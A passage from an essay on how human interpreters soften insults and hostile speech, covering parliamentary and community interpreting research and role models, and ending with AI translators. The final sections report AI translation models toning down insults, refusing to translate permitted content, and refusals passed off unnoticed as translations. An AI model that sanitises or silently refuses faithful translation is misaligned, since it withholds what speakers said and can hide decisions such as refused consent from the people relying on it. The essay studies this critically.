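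Her own figures don't fit this explanation neatly, though. The rudest speech contained 11 attacks, but its interpreter softened it less overall than other interpreters softened three speeches with four to six attacks each. The percentages also depend on what the researcher counts. If a speaker strings four insults together and the interpreter drops one, the result is one weakened attack when counting whole attacks, but three insults that kept their force when counting each insult separately. So it would be a mistake to treat any of these percentages as the rate at which interpreters soften insults.

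Both European Parliament studies also tested whether women soften more than men. Bartłomiejczyk found no significant difference. By her account, men in the other study weakened 56% of the blunter remarks and women 25%.

Experience may matter more, but its effect isn't clear. Wang's three most experienced interpreters had worked for over ten years. Two of them rendered 11 of the 18 attacks closely, far more than most of the others, and Wang suggests that interpreters become more faithful with experience. But the third rendered only three closely and got eight wrong.

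Xiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a role-play in which 11 professionals and 11 students interpreted between two businessmen. The script had five rude remarks and six excessively polite ones. Literal renderings made up 28% of the students' solutions and 7% of the professionals'. Business interpreters may learn on the job that clients want a pleasant meeting. If so, experience makes interpreters better at what their part of the profession rewards, even if that isn't accuracy.

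### Parliaments and public offices

Conference interpreters have more freedom to soften hostile speech than community interpreters do. Bartłomiejczyk finds a consistent rule in the codes and handbooks for community interpreters: the interpreter isn't a censor, and speakers are responsible for their own words. EU interpreters have no code of their own, and she considers the code of the International Association of Conference Interpreters much too general to settle whether they may soften a speaker's words.

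Influential handbooks for conference interpreters even recommend softening. In the 1950s Jean Herbert wrote that interpreters should preferably tone down certain offensive phrases that "may go further than the speaker intended", and that one who doesn't "does not fulfil his real mission". Roderick Jones wrote in a popular manual, first published in 1998, that an interpreter may sometimes tone down comments "to take the sting out of a meeting".

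A community interpreter can usually ask a speaker to slow down or repeat a sentence. An interpreter working from a booth can't ask a politician to do that, so some insults disappear simply because the interpreter missed them.

The victim of the insult is also less likely to depend on the interpreter. Van Rompuy, a Belgian, had no reason to listen to the Polish channel. The Polish version mainly reached bystanders, who could see Farage's face and hear the reaction in the chamber. A doctor who doesn't speak the father's language can see that he is angry, but only the interpreter can tell her what he said.

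Researchers have also found softening outside conferences. Bartłomiejczyk's list of such studies includes Sonja Pöllabauer's 2007 work on saving face in asylum hearings and Wadensjö's research on community interpreters. But these researchers didn't all count the same thing, so their findings can't be compared with the Polish figures to tell where softening is more common.

In 2014, Felberg and Šarić sent a survey about impoliteness to all 1,174 people on Norway's national register of interpreters. These community interpreters work in courts, hospitals, social services and similar places. The main survey received 286 replies, many of them incomplete. Many respondents said they never or very rarely encountered impoliteness. The researchers analysed 69 answers about how interpreters deal with it.

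In 39 of these answers, interpreters said they rendered the rudeness as faithfully as they could. One had passed on an accused person's abuse of the judge, including the swear word. Another said, "my role is to be a parrot." Only a few reported leaving rude words out or choosing milder ones. Thirteen mentioned commenting on the rudeness, for example by warning the listener that the next remark might hurt.

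These answers look very different from the Polish figures, and part of the difference is probably real, since registered interpreters in Norway agree to follow guidelines that forbid omissions. But the survey relies on self-reports, which leave out any softening that interpreters don't notice and may leave out deliberate softening that they have a reason to hide. The few who admitted softening are good evidence that it happens in public services, but not of how often.

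### Whom does softening protect?

An interpreter may soften a remark to protect the listener. One of the Norwegian interpreters always translated swearing but sometimes ignored indirect rudeness when the speaker didn't seem to mean it, because it might affect the listener in a way the speaker hadn't intended.

Other interpreters soften speech to protect the speaker. Herbert gives this reason for toning down phrases that go too far, but Bartłomiejczyk points out that a speaker may fully intend the offence. A Norwegian interpreter described a more complicated case, in which someone called a child welfare officer a whore. The interpreter asked, "What did you say?" The speaker answered, "Nothing," and the interpreter told the officer that "the interpreter did not understand what was said". The question gave the speaker a chance to take the word back, but the interpreter, the only person in the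 room who could have told the officer what had happened, told her something untrue.

Some of Wang's interpreters also softened speech to avoid conflict or keep the audience's attention on the purpose of the conference. Bartłomiejczyk raises the less flattering possibility that interpreters in the European Parliament were siding with a powerful institution against a small party that attacked it. A hospital interpreter who toned down patients' complaints to keep the peace would also be helping the hospital, even if that wasn't the intention.

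Lastly, interpreters protect themselves. They have to say the insult aloud, and one of Wang's participants worried that the audience would think the interpreter was rude, and that this could damage the interpreter's career. In the business role-play, a professional who had added "he says" explained, "I don't want to offend the client myself." Lenglet cites research by Claudia Monacelli, who argued that conference interpreters put their professional survival first. The interpreters she questioned said they had learned from watching senior colleagues how to distance themselves from a speaker.

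Interpreters also soften speech for reasons that have little to do with protecting anyone. Some of Wang's participants said that clients had told them not to interpret rudeness. Others had learned to use a pleasant voice at the microphone or didn't know enough rude words. Bartłomiejczyk adds that most people avoid taboo words by default and may find it hard to change this quickly when somebody else swears.

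### Telling the motives apart

A transcript can show that a remark became milder but not why. An interpreter who leaves out "henchman" may be concerned for Rehn, may be embarrassed or may not have heard the word. According to Bartłomiejczyk, Jemina Napier and Roz Baker classified only 26% of the omissions they studied among sign language interpreters as deliberate attempts to make the interpretation more effective.

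Researchers can ask interpreters straight afterwards why they changed or left out remarks. Wang's participants generally said they had weakened remarks on purpose, but had left out or mistranslated others because Farage spoke too fast. Xiang and colleagues interviewed their interpreters after the role-play. The professionals had left out 38 remarks, 29 of them to avoid causing offence or to help the conversation. The students had left out 26, only six of them for those reasons and most because they couldn't think of a translation.

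The two studies probably disagree about omissions because their interpreters worked in different conditions. An interpreter in a booth may drop a remark to keep up with a long, fast speech. In a conversation with short turns, as in a clinic, a professional interpreter who leaves out an insult is more likely to have done so deliberately.

Interviews can't fully separate the motives. People often don't know why they did something, even a few minutes later, and "I wanted to spare the listener" sounds better than "I was embarrassed". The interpreters in Wang's study also had no real audience to protect, so some were describing what they usually do at work.

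Andrzej Łyda and colleagues, whose work Bartłomiejczyk describes, had trainee interpreters in Poland render speeches of praise and criticism, some addressed to students at the trainees' own university and others to an Olympic team. The trainees were several times more likely to make a remark less direct when it was about fellow students. This suggests that identifying with the listeners matters, but the trainees may also have been protecting their own face, since they belonged to the group. They toned down the praise as well, so they weren't only shielding people from unkindness.

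A better test would give the same interpreters the same insult in different situations. If they mainly want to protect the listener, they should soften it less when its target has left the room. If they want to protect themselves, they should soften it less after someone reminds both parties that the words are the speaker's. If they soften insults because the speaker talks too fast, they should lose just as many compliments at the same speed.

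### Keeping the conversation going

The usual defence of softening is that a conversation can't achieve anything once the parties have stopped talking. Most of the 22 interpreters, students and academics who answered Lenglet's questionnaire thought interpreters could legitimately depart from the role of faithful spokesperson when a speaker threatened someone's face. The defence is strongest when a literal version would sound ruder than the speaker intended, but choosing a better equivalent in such cases is accurate interpreting in Hale's sense. These cases therefore don't justify weakening an insult that the speaker meant.

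There is little evidence that softening deliberate hostility helps. Xiang and colleagues asked ten bilingual linguists to rate the interpreters' wording, and the linguists judged that over 90% of the changes professionals made to the rude remarks had reduced the threat to face. This shows that the interpreters were good at sounding polite, but not that their politeness helped the negotiation, because lecturers played the businessmen from a script and had no real deal to lose.

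Softening can even make relations worse. Xiang and colleagues cite case studies of real business visits and conferences, by Helen Spencer-Oatey and Jianyu Xing and by Hu, in which interpreters left out face-threatening remarks to protect the people involved. The omissions increased misunderstanding and tension. One side might complain, hear a cheerful reply and conclude that the other side doesn't care, when the other side never heard the complaint.

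The objection to softening is that hostile remarks often contain information the listener needs. Farage warned the Parliament that if it rejected a sensible trade deal, the consequences would be far worse for the EU than for Britain. One of Wang's interpreters rendered this as an appeal to make sensible deals that would benefit everyone. An official who heard only the Chinese would have learned that Britain wanted a deal, but not that Farage had made a threat.

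In the business role-play, the British visitor refused a painting by saying, "I feel very awkward about taking this painting." A student interpreter turned the refusal into an acceptance, telling the Chinese host, "It's my great honour taking this painting." That change would leave the visitor with an unwanted painting, but an interpreter who changed the father's sentence in the same way would be giving the doctor permission to examine his son.

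According to Xiang and colleagues, a 1999 study by Alexander Krouglov found that interpreters who add polite forms in police interviews can give officers an inaccurate impression and may cause them to miss something important. A detective who hears "I would rather he didn't come round again" may not realise that the witness is frightened.

A change of tone can alter what people think of the speaker even if the facts stay the same, as Hale's experiment with the four witnesses showed. Susan Berk-Seligson found that interpreters also influenced jurors by adding or leaving out polite expressions. A doctor might likewise trust a father more because the interpreter is polite, or take his complaint less seriously because he seems calm.

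None of the counts or experiments described here measured what happened to the parties afterwards, such as whether a patient got the right treatment or an applicant got asylum. The business case studies come closest because they cover real tension, but they involved few people and had no comparison group. A researcher could hire actors to play the father and the interpreter, give some doctors the full sentence and others the softened version, and compare how many in each group stopped the examination. That would show whether softening changes what doctors do, but not what happens to real children.

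An interpreter may be able to calm a quarrel without softening the insults. When an argument escalates, one of the Norwegian interpreters reminds the speakers that an interpreter is impartial and must interpret everything, so it is up to them to think about what they say. The interpreter wrote, "Oddly enough, this helps!"

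## Describing a role by what the interpreter does

The Norwegian interpreter who calms quarrels by reminding people that an interpreter must interpret everything doesn't fit any of the four roles well. The reminder doesn't translate or explain anything the parties have said, and it favours neither side. Some researchers have therefore stopped using named roles and instead describe what an interpreter does at a given moment, or how the interpreter decides what to do.

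### What a label leaves out

Interpreters change roles from one minute to the next, so no single label fits for long. Dean and Pollard (2018), in *Promoting the Use of Normative Ethics in the Practice Profession*, add that a label only describes a pattern of behaviour and can't establish whether the behaviour is right. They compare justifying a decision with a role label to measuring a room with the colour blue.

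Labels can also conflict. The American register of sign language interpreters publishes papers that describe interpreters as members of the hospital or school team, while many interpreters think of themselves as deaf people's allies. If a deaf patient objects to what the hospital team is doing, an interpreter can't follow both labels and can't tell from them which takes priority. This criticism applies mainly to labels used alone. NCIHC lists duties for its conduit role, so an interpreter can use the list to decide what to do next.

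Even so, interpreters often think they should depart from their official duties. In a British study by Tate and Turner, 99% of sign language interpreters said they would intervene if a patient had clearly misunderstood the dangers of a drug. The researchers also asked about a deaf woman who doesn't want to know her baby's sex, and whose doctor suddenly says during a scan that it's a boy. In that case, 77% said they would do something other than simply interpret. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee (2013), in *Getting to the Core of Role*, point out that interpreters who chose the least harmful course described it as "stepping out of role". They argue that there is something wrong with a role that interpreters must leave to do the right thing.

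Claiming to have been "out of role" is also a poor excuse for breaching the interpreters' code of conduct, because it would excuse any breach. *Introduction to Role-Space*, a website about the role-space model, compares the phrase to a "Get Out of Jail Free" card in Monopoly.

### Role-space

Llewellyn-Jones and Lee propose an alternative called role-space, the room for manoeuvre that an interpreter has in a particular interaction. They plot it on three axes: presentation of self, alignment with the parties, and management of the interaction.

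Presentation of self is how far the interpreter behaves as a person in their own right. At the low end, interpreters speak only to render other people's words and don't answer questions put to them. At the high end, they introduce themselves by name, say "I" and make small talk. Many trainers recommend the low end so that the interpreter doesn't get in the way, but this can confuse people. Leeds surveyed doctors in a large British city about who they thought was interpreting for their deaf patients. Their practices used only fully qualified sign language interpreters, but 54% of the doctors thought the interpreter was a friend, 15% a caregiver and 8% a social worker.

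Alignment is how much the interpreter shows interest and understanding to each party through nods, murmurs, posture and style of speech. It doesn't require agreement. Most people take a blank face as disapproval or incomprehension, even if the interpreter means it to be neutral. In one of Wadensjö's recordings, a midwife and a pregnant woman lost enthusiasm for their conversation because the interpreter didn't laugh when they did. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee want interpreters to be "bi-partial", showing equal interest in both sides.

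Management covers turn-taking, requests to repeat something, and what to do when people talk at once. Interpreters can do far more of this in a clinic than in a conference booth. Good management can be barely noticeable. For example, when a listener says "really?" during someone's story, the interpreter can quickly interpret it and let the speaker continue, instead of telling everyone to speak one at a time.

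Rosenberg was not constantly intervening in the 11 paediatric consultations where he studied his own interpreting, even though direct renditions made up less than half of the total. In 26.9% of cases, the doctor and parents understood each other without him, and another 12.8% were expanded or shortened renditions. Clarifications made up only about 3%.

An interpreter's role-space can change several times in a day. Llewellyn-Jones once interpreted, with a colleague, for the defence team of a deaf man facing a long prison sentence. In the morning meeting with the barrister, the interpreters were polite but reserved, and freely checked that everyone had understood. Whenever the barrister left the room, the others talked about holidays and the weather. The interpreters joined in, and if someone asked one of them a question, the other interpreted the answer. In court that afternoon, they said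 little for themselves beyond stating their names and qualifications and taking an oath, and they needed permission to ask for clarification. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee admit that interpreters may be reluctant to interrupt a court, and that this could affect the outcome.

Role-space works less well for the father in the paediatrician's clinic. Suppose the interpreter renders his insult and refusal in full, then tells both parties that the word he used is a little milder than "idiot". Presentation of self rises because the interpreter is openly speaking for themselves, and management rises because they have taken a turn. Alignment can stay equal.

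Suppose the interpreter says only, "He is unhappy and would prefer another doctor." They haven't spoken for themselves or visibly managed anything, and they may have nodded equally to both parties. Someone plotting their role from a silent video would take them for a conduit. We could count the softening as hidden management, since it heads off a quarrel, but then the doctor and a researcher who knows both languages would draw different shapes for the same moment. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee assume that the interpreting is faithful and ask how an interpreter should behave while doing it. None of their axes measures how far a rendition departs from the original.

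### Demands, controls and consequences

The demand control schema is a method for choosing what to do. *Raciocínio ético baseado no contexto da interpretação* (Dean and Pollard, 2020), the Portuguese translation of a 2011 article, adapts it from Robert Karasek's research on stress at work. Karasek argued that workers meet the demands of a job with "controls", such as training, experience or authority. Stress and poor work become more likely when the controls don't match the demands.

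Dean and Pollard sort an interpreter's demands into four kinds:

- Environmental demands come from the setting. *Decision-making in paediatric palliative care interpreting* uses the schema and notes that a setting often has goals of its own.
- Interpersonal demands come from how the people present deal with one another.
- Paralinguistic demands come from how people speak or sign, for instance too fast or too quietly.
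- Intrapersonal demands come from the interpreter's own thoughts, feelings and physical state.

The interpreter picks out the main demand and then considers whatever else affects the choice of response. For example, if an interpreter can't hear a school economics teacher, asking for a repeat causes little disruption, but interrupting a politician's inaugural speech for the same reason would cause much more. The interpreter considers several responses, from doing nothing to stepping in openly, and predicts the consequences of each. Any response may create a new demand that the interpreter also has to deal with.

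An interpreter's decisions can be judged by their results instead of by fixed rules. In Dean and Pollard's example, a therapist has spent weeks trying to get a withdrawn eight-year-old deaf girl to take part in play therapy. When the girl asks to play basketball, the therapist asks whom she wants on her team, and she points to the interpreter. An interpreter following a rule against taking part would refuse, but one who thought about the consequences might play, with the therapist's guidance, because refusing could undo the first progress anyone had made.

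### The father's insult under the schema

In the paediatrician's clinic, the main demand is a single sentence that both insults the doctor and refuses consent. The father is shouting, and the interpreter is embarrassed at having to call a doctor an idiot. Suppose also that the doctor is already reaching for the boy's arm. The table compares three responses.

| Response | Likely benefit | Likely harm | New demand |
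|---|---|---|---|
| Full rendition | The doctor knows she must stop | The insult hurts her, and she may reply in kind | Both parties may start shouting at once |
| Softened rendition | The doctor stays calm | She may examine the boy against his father's instruction | The father protests, and the doctor doesn't know why |
| Full rendition with an open comment | The doctor knows she must stop, and how strong the word was | The comment takes time and may annoy the father | Either party may question the comment |

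The softened rendition has the worst consequences here because the doctor is about to touch the child. If the examination were over and the father said only "You are an idiot" on his way out, softening would do much less damage. An interpreter who looked only at consequences might choose it in that case, though Hale would still call it inaccurate.

Dean and Pollard consider values as well as consequences. In their 2018 chapter, they list accuracy and respect for people's autonomy among the profession's values, and they accept that values can conflict. For example, an interpreter at a spelling test may have no sign for a word, but fingerspelling it would give a deaf pupil the answer. An interpreter who gives up one value for another must deal with the results and explain the reasons to everyone concerned. An interpreter could therefore sometimes justify softening hostile speech, but hardly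 ever doing so in secret.

The schema also draws attention to what an interpreter could have done earlier. Dean and Pollard describe an interpreter who lost patience with a hospital technician as he tried to get an elderly deaf woman with a head injury into a gown while she was attached to a heart monitor. She was slow to respond because she had to watch the interpreter, the cords and her social worker. The technician sighed, raised his voice and began pulling off her bathrobe, and the interpreter told him he would need to have more patience. Colleagues who later discussed the case suggested explaining the delay to him as soon as he grew frustrated, or even before he started. They also thought he might have been afraid she would fall again.

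Similarly, the father's interpreter could tell both parties at the start of the appointment that everything they say will be interpreted in full, including anything said in anger. The father might then choose his words differently, and if he didn't, the doctor would be less likely to blame the interpreter for them.

The main weakness of the schema is that interpreters have to predict consequences within seconds, and their own feelings can influence the prediction. Someone who dreads confrontation will easily persuade themselves that a softer version is best for everyone. Dean and Pollard (2022) address this risk in *Improving interpreters’ normative ethics discourse by imparting principled-reasoning through case analysis*, where they discuss Ellen, an interpreter who held a deaf patient's hand during painful surgery. The patient had been grabbing at things and had knocked a container off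 a table that also held sterile instruments. A colleague told Ellen that if she felt like holding someone's hand, she should do it. Dean and Pollard class this advice as reasoning from personal interest, and say the better justification was that holding the patient's hand stopped the patient from disrupting the operation.

Other interpreters on Ellen's training course asked whether she had needed to interpret at the time and whether a nurse could have held the patient's hand instead. Dean and Pollard treat these questions as a sign of too much concern for rules. But the questions are also about consequences, because a sign language interpreter can't sign properly while holding someone's hand.

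In her thesis, *Sign language interpreters’ ethical discourse and moral reasoning patterns*, Dean analysed how 25 American interpreters responded to six ethical scenarios and compared the results with a standard test of moral reasoning. On both measures, the interpreters preferred to reason by upholding norms. Dean and Pollard report that learning the schema improves interpreters' reasoning and confidence. Evidence on whether patients and doctors also do better would be more useful.

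### How visible interpreters think they are

Where interpreters work may matter more than the model they learn in training. In *Revisiting the Interpreter's Role*, Angelelli (2004) surveyed conference, court and medical or community interpreters in Canada, Mexico and the United States. She developed a questionnaire, the Interpreter's Interpersonal Role Inventory, to measure how visible interpreters think they are as participants in a conversation. After piloting it and checking its reliability, she examined whether interpreters' answers varied with their setting and their social background, including age, gender, education and income.

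Shabana (2005) reports in *Translation*, a review of the book, that medical and court interpreters considered their role visible, because their work involves them more in the communication. Conference interpreters saw themselves as invisible, though some contradicted themselves. Shabana would have liked more detail about how Angelelli ran the survey.

The result for medical and conference interpreters is close to what role-space would predict. The result for court interpreters is more surprising, because Llewellyn-Jones and Lee describe them as having less freedom than interpreters in a consultation. Perhaps court interpreters rarely speak for themselves but are very noticeable when they do, because they have to stop the proceedings and ask a judge's permission.

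The inventory records what interpreters believe about themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do to a message. The Polish interpreters who softened nearly three-quarters of the attacks in the European Parliament were conference interpreters, the group that thought of itself as invisible in Angelelli's survey. An interpreter in a booth can easily feel invisible while changing a lot, because hardly anyone can notice the changes.

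### Can the parties predict a flexible interpreter?

Interpreters are harder to predict under flexible accounts of their role. If the paediatrician knows that her interpreter renders everything, she can take "He is unhappy" as the father's own view. If the interpreter weighs the consequences of each sentence, the paediatrician can't tell whether the father said that or something much worse, and the father can't tell what she has heard.

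Llewellyn-Jones and Lee could reply that interpreters don't choose their role-space freely, because the nature of the interaction determines it. This answer works well for court, where everyone knows the procedure. But in a medical appointment, one sentence can turn a check-up into a quarrel, and the doctor, the father and the interpreter may each have a different idea of what the new situation allows.

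They could also point out that fixed roles haven't made interpreters very predictable in practice. Most of the doctors in Leeds's survey didn't realise they were working with a professional interpreter, so they can hardly have known which rules that person was following. Nartowska's study of criminal proceedings, which Dal Fovo and Niemants mention in their introduction to a collection of research papers, found that clients often have confused and conflicting ideas of the court interpreter's role. This weakens the case for the old labels, but it doesn't make a flexible interpreter any easier to predict.

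Dean and Pollard give a better answer, accepting that some rules are necessary to protect the people who use interpreters and wanting interpreters to be open about the reasons for their decisions. But an explanation afterwards comes too late for a doctor who has already examined the boy, so the parties need to know beforehand what the interpreter will tell them.

Llewellyn-Jones and Lee dislike long opening speeches about what the interpreter will do, because these make a conversation feel abnormal before it has begun. A short promise should be enough: "I'll interpret everything, and if I ever change or add something, I'll tell you both." The interpreter can then use their judgement about when to interrupt, how friendly to be and what to explain, and the parties can still rely on the renditions. So a flexible account can answer the objection, but only if it includes at least one fixed rule.

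### Six questions about an altered rendition

Role-space and the demand control schema weren't designed to assess softened speech, but together with the arguments about conduits, brokers and advocates, they suggest six questions to ask about any altered rendition. The list is a synthesis and doesn't come from any one of these researchers.

1. **What changed?** An interpreter who drops "henchman" removes an insult. One who turns "you are not touching my son" into a preference removes a decision that the doctor has to respect. A calmer voice is also a change, even if every word is accurate.
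2. **Whom did the interpreter tell?** The interpreter who asked a medical resident how to convey his delight at a patient's scoliosis was open with the resident but not with the patient. Both parties have an interest in knowing.
3. **Who benefits?** It may be the listener, the speaker, the institution or the interpreter, and often it is several of them. A quiet appointment suits the clinic and the interpreter even when the father gains nothing from it.
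4. **Who authorised it?** A speaker can take back their own insult. A doctor can ask not to hear abuse, but she can't agree on the father's behalf to hide his refusal from her.
5. **What did the interpreter know?** The Polish interpreter who changed "Mr Buzek" to "President Buzek" knew what Polish courtesy requires. An interpreter who puts a father's anger down to his culture may only be guessing.
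6. **Can the parties recover the original?** They can if there is a recording and someone to translate it, or if the interpreter remembers the words and is willing to repeat them. But they also need a reason to ask.

A serious failure on one question can outweigh good answers to the rest, so the answers can't be added up into a score. Suppose the interpreter tells the paediatrician, "He insulted you, and he does not allow you to touch his son again," and tells the father about leaving out the exact word. The doctor knows that she must stop and can ask what the insult was, and the father can insist that she hear it. If the interpreter instead says, "He is unhappy and would prefer another doctor," the doctor doesn't hear the refusal, and neither she nor the father has any reason to ask what was left out.

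## How an AI translator comes to soften hostile speech

A father who uses a translation app at the clinic instead of an interpreter could have the same problem. He says, "You are an idiot, and you are not touching my son again," and the app translates this for the paediatrician, in a pleasant voice, as "I'm not happy, and I'd prefer another doctor." Because the app uses "I", the doctor has even less reason to suspect that the father didn't choose those words.

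Researchers have found that some AI translators tone down insults, some refuse to translate them, and others translate them in full. Nobody seems to have measured how often each happens when two people talk through an AI translator. Most existing tests use written text, and hardly any count softened insults. They show that softening can happen, but they don't give a rate to compare with the figures for human interpreters in the European Parliament.

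### Tests on hostile text

The clearest account of softening comes from Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*. They used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to translate Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is a colloquial Singaporean English full of Malay and Hokkien slang. They wanted offensive posts to stay offensive so that the translations would be useful for content moderation. They gave the model up to 20 examples of good translations that human annotators had chosen or written.

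Raters then scored a sample of 200 translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed meaning and tone. The Malay translations averaged 4.09, the Chinese 3.83 and the Tamil only 2.49. The raters said the Tamil translations were often flat or too clean, with insults softened and rude words replaced by polite ones, even when the basic meaning was right.

Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and both marked strictly. Even those that annotators had approved as examples averaged just 3.30. Ge and colleagues also point out that much Singlish slang has no Tamil equivalent. Some of the softening may have come from the volunteers who prepared the examples, since they worked in the public sector and were themselves strict about harmful language.

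*Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a conference talk given in Tilburg in July 2026, compared two Google products on English film subtitles that contained hate speech. According to the talk's abstract, Google Translate translated the hate speech into Italian without softening it. Early versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, deflected or neutralised it, and the latest versions tested refused the task. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often each outcome occurred.

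*A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations*, another study of film dialogue, found that ChatGPT softened the swearing in two English-language films less than professional subtitlers did. The subtitlers most often deleted it, while ChatGPT most often translated a taboo expression with another taboo expression. The study treats this as a weakness in ChatGPT because the professional subtitles suited Indonesian norms better. But ChatGPT's approach would be more useful to a doctor who needs to know what a father said.

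Indirect evidence also suggests that a good deal of hostility survives translation. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities translated online comments into English, then ran software on the translations to detect toxic (abusive, hateful or obscene) language. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English detector outperformed the best off-the-shelf detector for the original language. This would have been very unlikely if the translators had removed all the abuse. But a detector only has to rank abusive comments above harmless ones, so it might still do fairly well if a translator turned every slur into a mild insult.

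*DetoxLLM* (2024), by contrast, reports that toxic English text received low scores from a toxicity detector after being translated into other languages and back. The abuse could have disappeared in either translation, but a remark in a clinic is translated only once, so it may not be softened in the same way.

### Politeness drifts towards the middle

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured tone more directly. They trained a separate model for each language to score politeness from 0 to 1, using messages between Wikipedia editors that native speakers had rated. In English, "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024, which puts it among the rudest of the examples. The researchers then compared English messages translated into Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with messages that people had written in those languages.

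The translations' politeness scores clustered in the middle of the scale. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, was 0.20 for native Japanese and 0.09 for Japanese translated from English. It was also lower for translations than for native text in Chinese (0.13 versus 0.20) and Spanish (0.17 versus 0.23). Native speakers write both very rude and very polite messages, but these were rare among the translations.

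Part of this narrowing could come from the scoring. A model trained on native writing may give translated text middling scores because the text looks unfamiliar. If the effect is real, it would make an insult seem milder but also make a warm apology seem cooler, unlike the softening of an interpreter who wants to keep the peace.

Developers who check only automatic scores for translation quality could easily miss the problem and release a translator that softens every quarrel. Havaldar and colleagues also calculated two popular scores of this kind. The two mostly agreed with each other, but neither rose reliably when a translation kept the original's style.

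### Refusals that nobody notices

Even a refusal to translate, which should be easier to spot than a softened insult, can go unnoticed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes building a multilingual dataset for AI safety, which required translations of harmful requests. One translation service refused in Swahili. The software that checked for refusals searched only for English phrases, so it accepted the refusal as the translation.

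A spoken refusal could be confusing. If an app answers the father's outburst with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in English, the paediatrician may think the father said it.

*LLMs for Translation* (2025) similarly warns that when a model refuses to translate a sentence, a program may move on to the next one without the reader learning that anything is missing. The paper adds that the missing sentence may be the one a victim of violence most needed to convey. It describes using Gemini to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman captive. Google's safety settings got in the way, although the memoir contains historical terms such as "infidel" and does not call for violence.

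The available refusal counts are weak evidence of how AI translators handle insults, because they come from old models and a test set with few sensitive sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations in a standard test set and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. Whether a sentence was translated could also depend on the target language. An English sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived was translated into Polish, but a request for Czech triggered the content filter.

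Automatic counts can also be wrong. For *Translate, then Detect*, people checked a sample of the outputs that software had labelled as refusals by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They confirmed every label in German and Thai, but only 40% in Levantine Arabic.

### How to count softened insults

Studies of human translators offer a better way to measure softening. Tomczyk (2026), in *Cultural Differences in Swearing*, compared 102 Polish swear words from a video game with its English and Chinese versions. She recorded whether the translators omitted each one, toned it down, kept its strength, strengthened it or replaced it with ordinary language. A researcher could use the same categories for an AI translator, add one for refusals, and record separately whether the translation kept practical content, such as the father's withdrawal of consent.

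This would take people who know both languages well. Tomczyk surveyed native speakers of Chinese and Polish because dictionaries don't show how strong a swear word is. Another language model can't always replace such people. *HaloGuard 1.0* used one to reject translations that softened or sanitised a harmful request, but in a trial with Amharic the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The paper reports switching it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Patients who speak these languages may have trouble finding a human interpreter and so may depend on an app, but an automatic check on the app is least reliable in their languages.

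### A hostile sentence in a speech translation system

Many speech translators work in steps. Speech recognition turns the father's speech into text, a translation model turns that into English text, a filter may check the result, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Each step can lose some of his hostility. The outputs in the table are invented.

| Stage | What might come out |
|---|---|
| Recognition | "You are an \*\*\*\*\*, and you are not touching my son again," in his own language |
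| Translation | "You are being unreasonable, and I would rather you didn't touch my son again." |
| Filtering | Nothing |
| Synthetic voice | The full sentence, in the tone of a satnav giving directions |

The speech recognition software has to transcribe shouted speech while a child cries and perhaps two people talk at once. It may replace an unfamiliar insult with a more common word that sounds similar, and many speech recognition services can mask swear words with asterisks. The translation model receives only the text, so it can't recover anything lost at this stage. The text also doesn't record volume, so a sentence the father shouted looks the same as one he muttered.

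Hostility can disappear in translation without any change of policy or attitude. Suppose the father speaks Turkish and has been using the respectful word for "you". When he gets angry, he switches to the familiar one, which a stranger could take as an insult in itself. English has only one "you", so even a careful translation loses the switch. A human interpreter has the same difficulty but can mention the switch to the listener.

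A filter is usually separate from the translation model and can act on the text going in, the text coming out or both. Microsoft says the hate category of its content filter includes offensive and vulgar language aimed at specific individuals. "Idiot" is probably too mild to trigger it, but a worse word from the father might. A filter that blocks the whole output, rather than masking only the offensive word, also blocks his refusal of consent.

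Even if every earlier step preserves the speaker's hostility, the synthetic voice can remove it. Most synthetic voices sound even and friendly unless a developer changes them. Some newer systems try to carry the speaker's own vocal style into the translation, and some translate speech directly into speech without producing text in between. The voice matters more on the telephone, where the doctor can't see the father's face as she can in the clinic and has only the voice to go by.

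These losses can add up. A recogniser might miss the insult, a translation model might turn the refusal into a preference, and a calm voice might make the preference sound weak. If the system keeps the original recording and the text from each step, rather than only the final English, someone can find out later where the sentence changed.

### Milder wording in the training data

AI translators learn largely from translations by people, who tend to soften hostile speech. In the video game Tomczyk studied, the 102 Polish swear words became 84 in the English dubbing, including some the translators added, and 69 in the Chinese subtitles. Tomczyk cites earlier research by Wu, which found that translators working from English into Chinese omitted, softened or replaced swear words more often than they matched them. A model trained on thousands of such subtitles will learn to omit swear words as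 part of translating correctly.

Models also tend to choose likely words. If five English words could translate the father's insult, and the mildest is also the most common, a model is more likely to choose it because it is common, not because it is polite. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) found that human and machine translations both moved towards the amount of emotional language that is usual in the target language. Only the machine translations narrowed the text's range of meaning, particularly among words about knowledge and certainty. So a machine might also blur the difference between a father who knows that the doctor gave the wrong dose and one who only suspects it.

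Some hostility gets lost because the model doesn't recognise it. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) tested models on a kind of Chinese internet slang in which writers disguise what they mean, for example with words that sound like other words. Every model translated disguised toxic expressions less well than harmless ones. The models did better when they recognised that a word stood in for one that sounded the same. When a model misses the disguise, it may produce a harmless sentence, and a reader could easily think it softened the original on purpose.

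### Preference training and refusal training

Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it to behave as an assistant. In preference training, people or another AI model compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If those are polite, the model may learn to be polite in general, even when translating, where the tone should come from the speaker. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests.

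Training of this kind affects what models write. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four base models from Meta and Google with the versions the companies had trained to follow instructions. All four produced less toxic text after the training. That study didn't involve translation, though, and a model could stop writing insults of its own and still translate other people's accurately.

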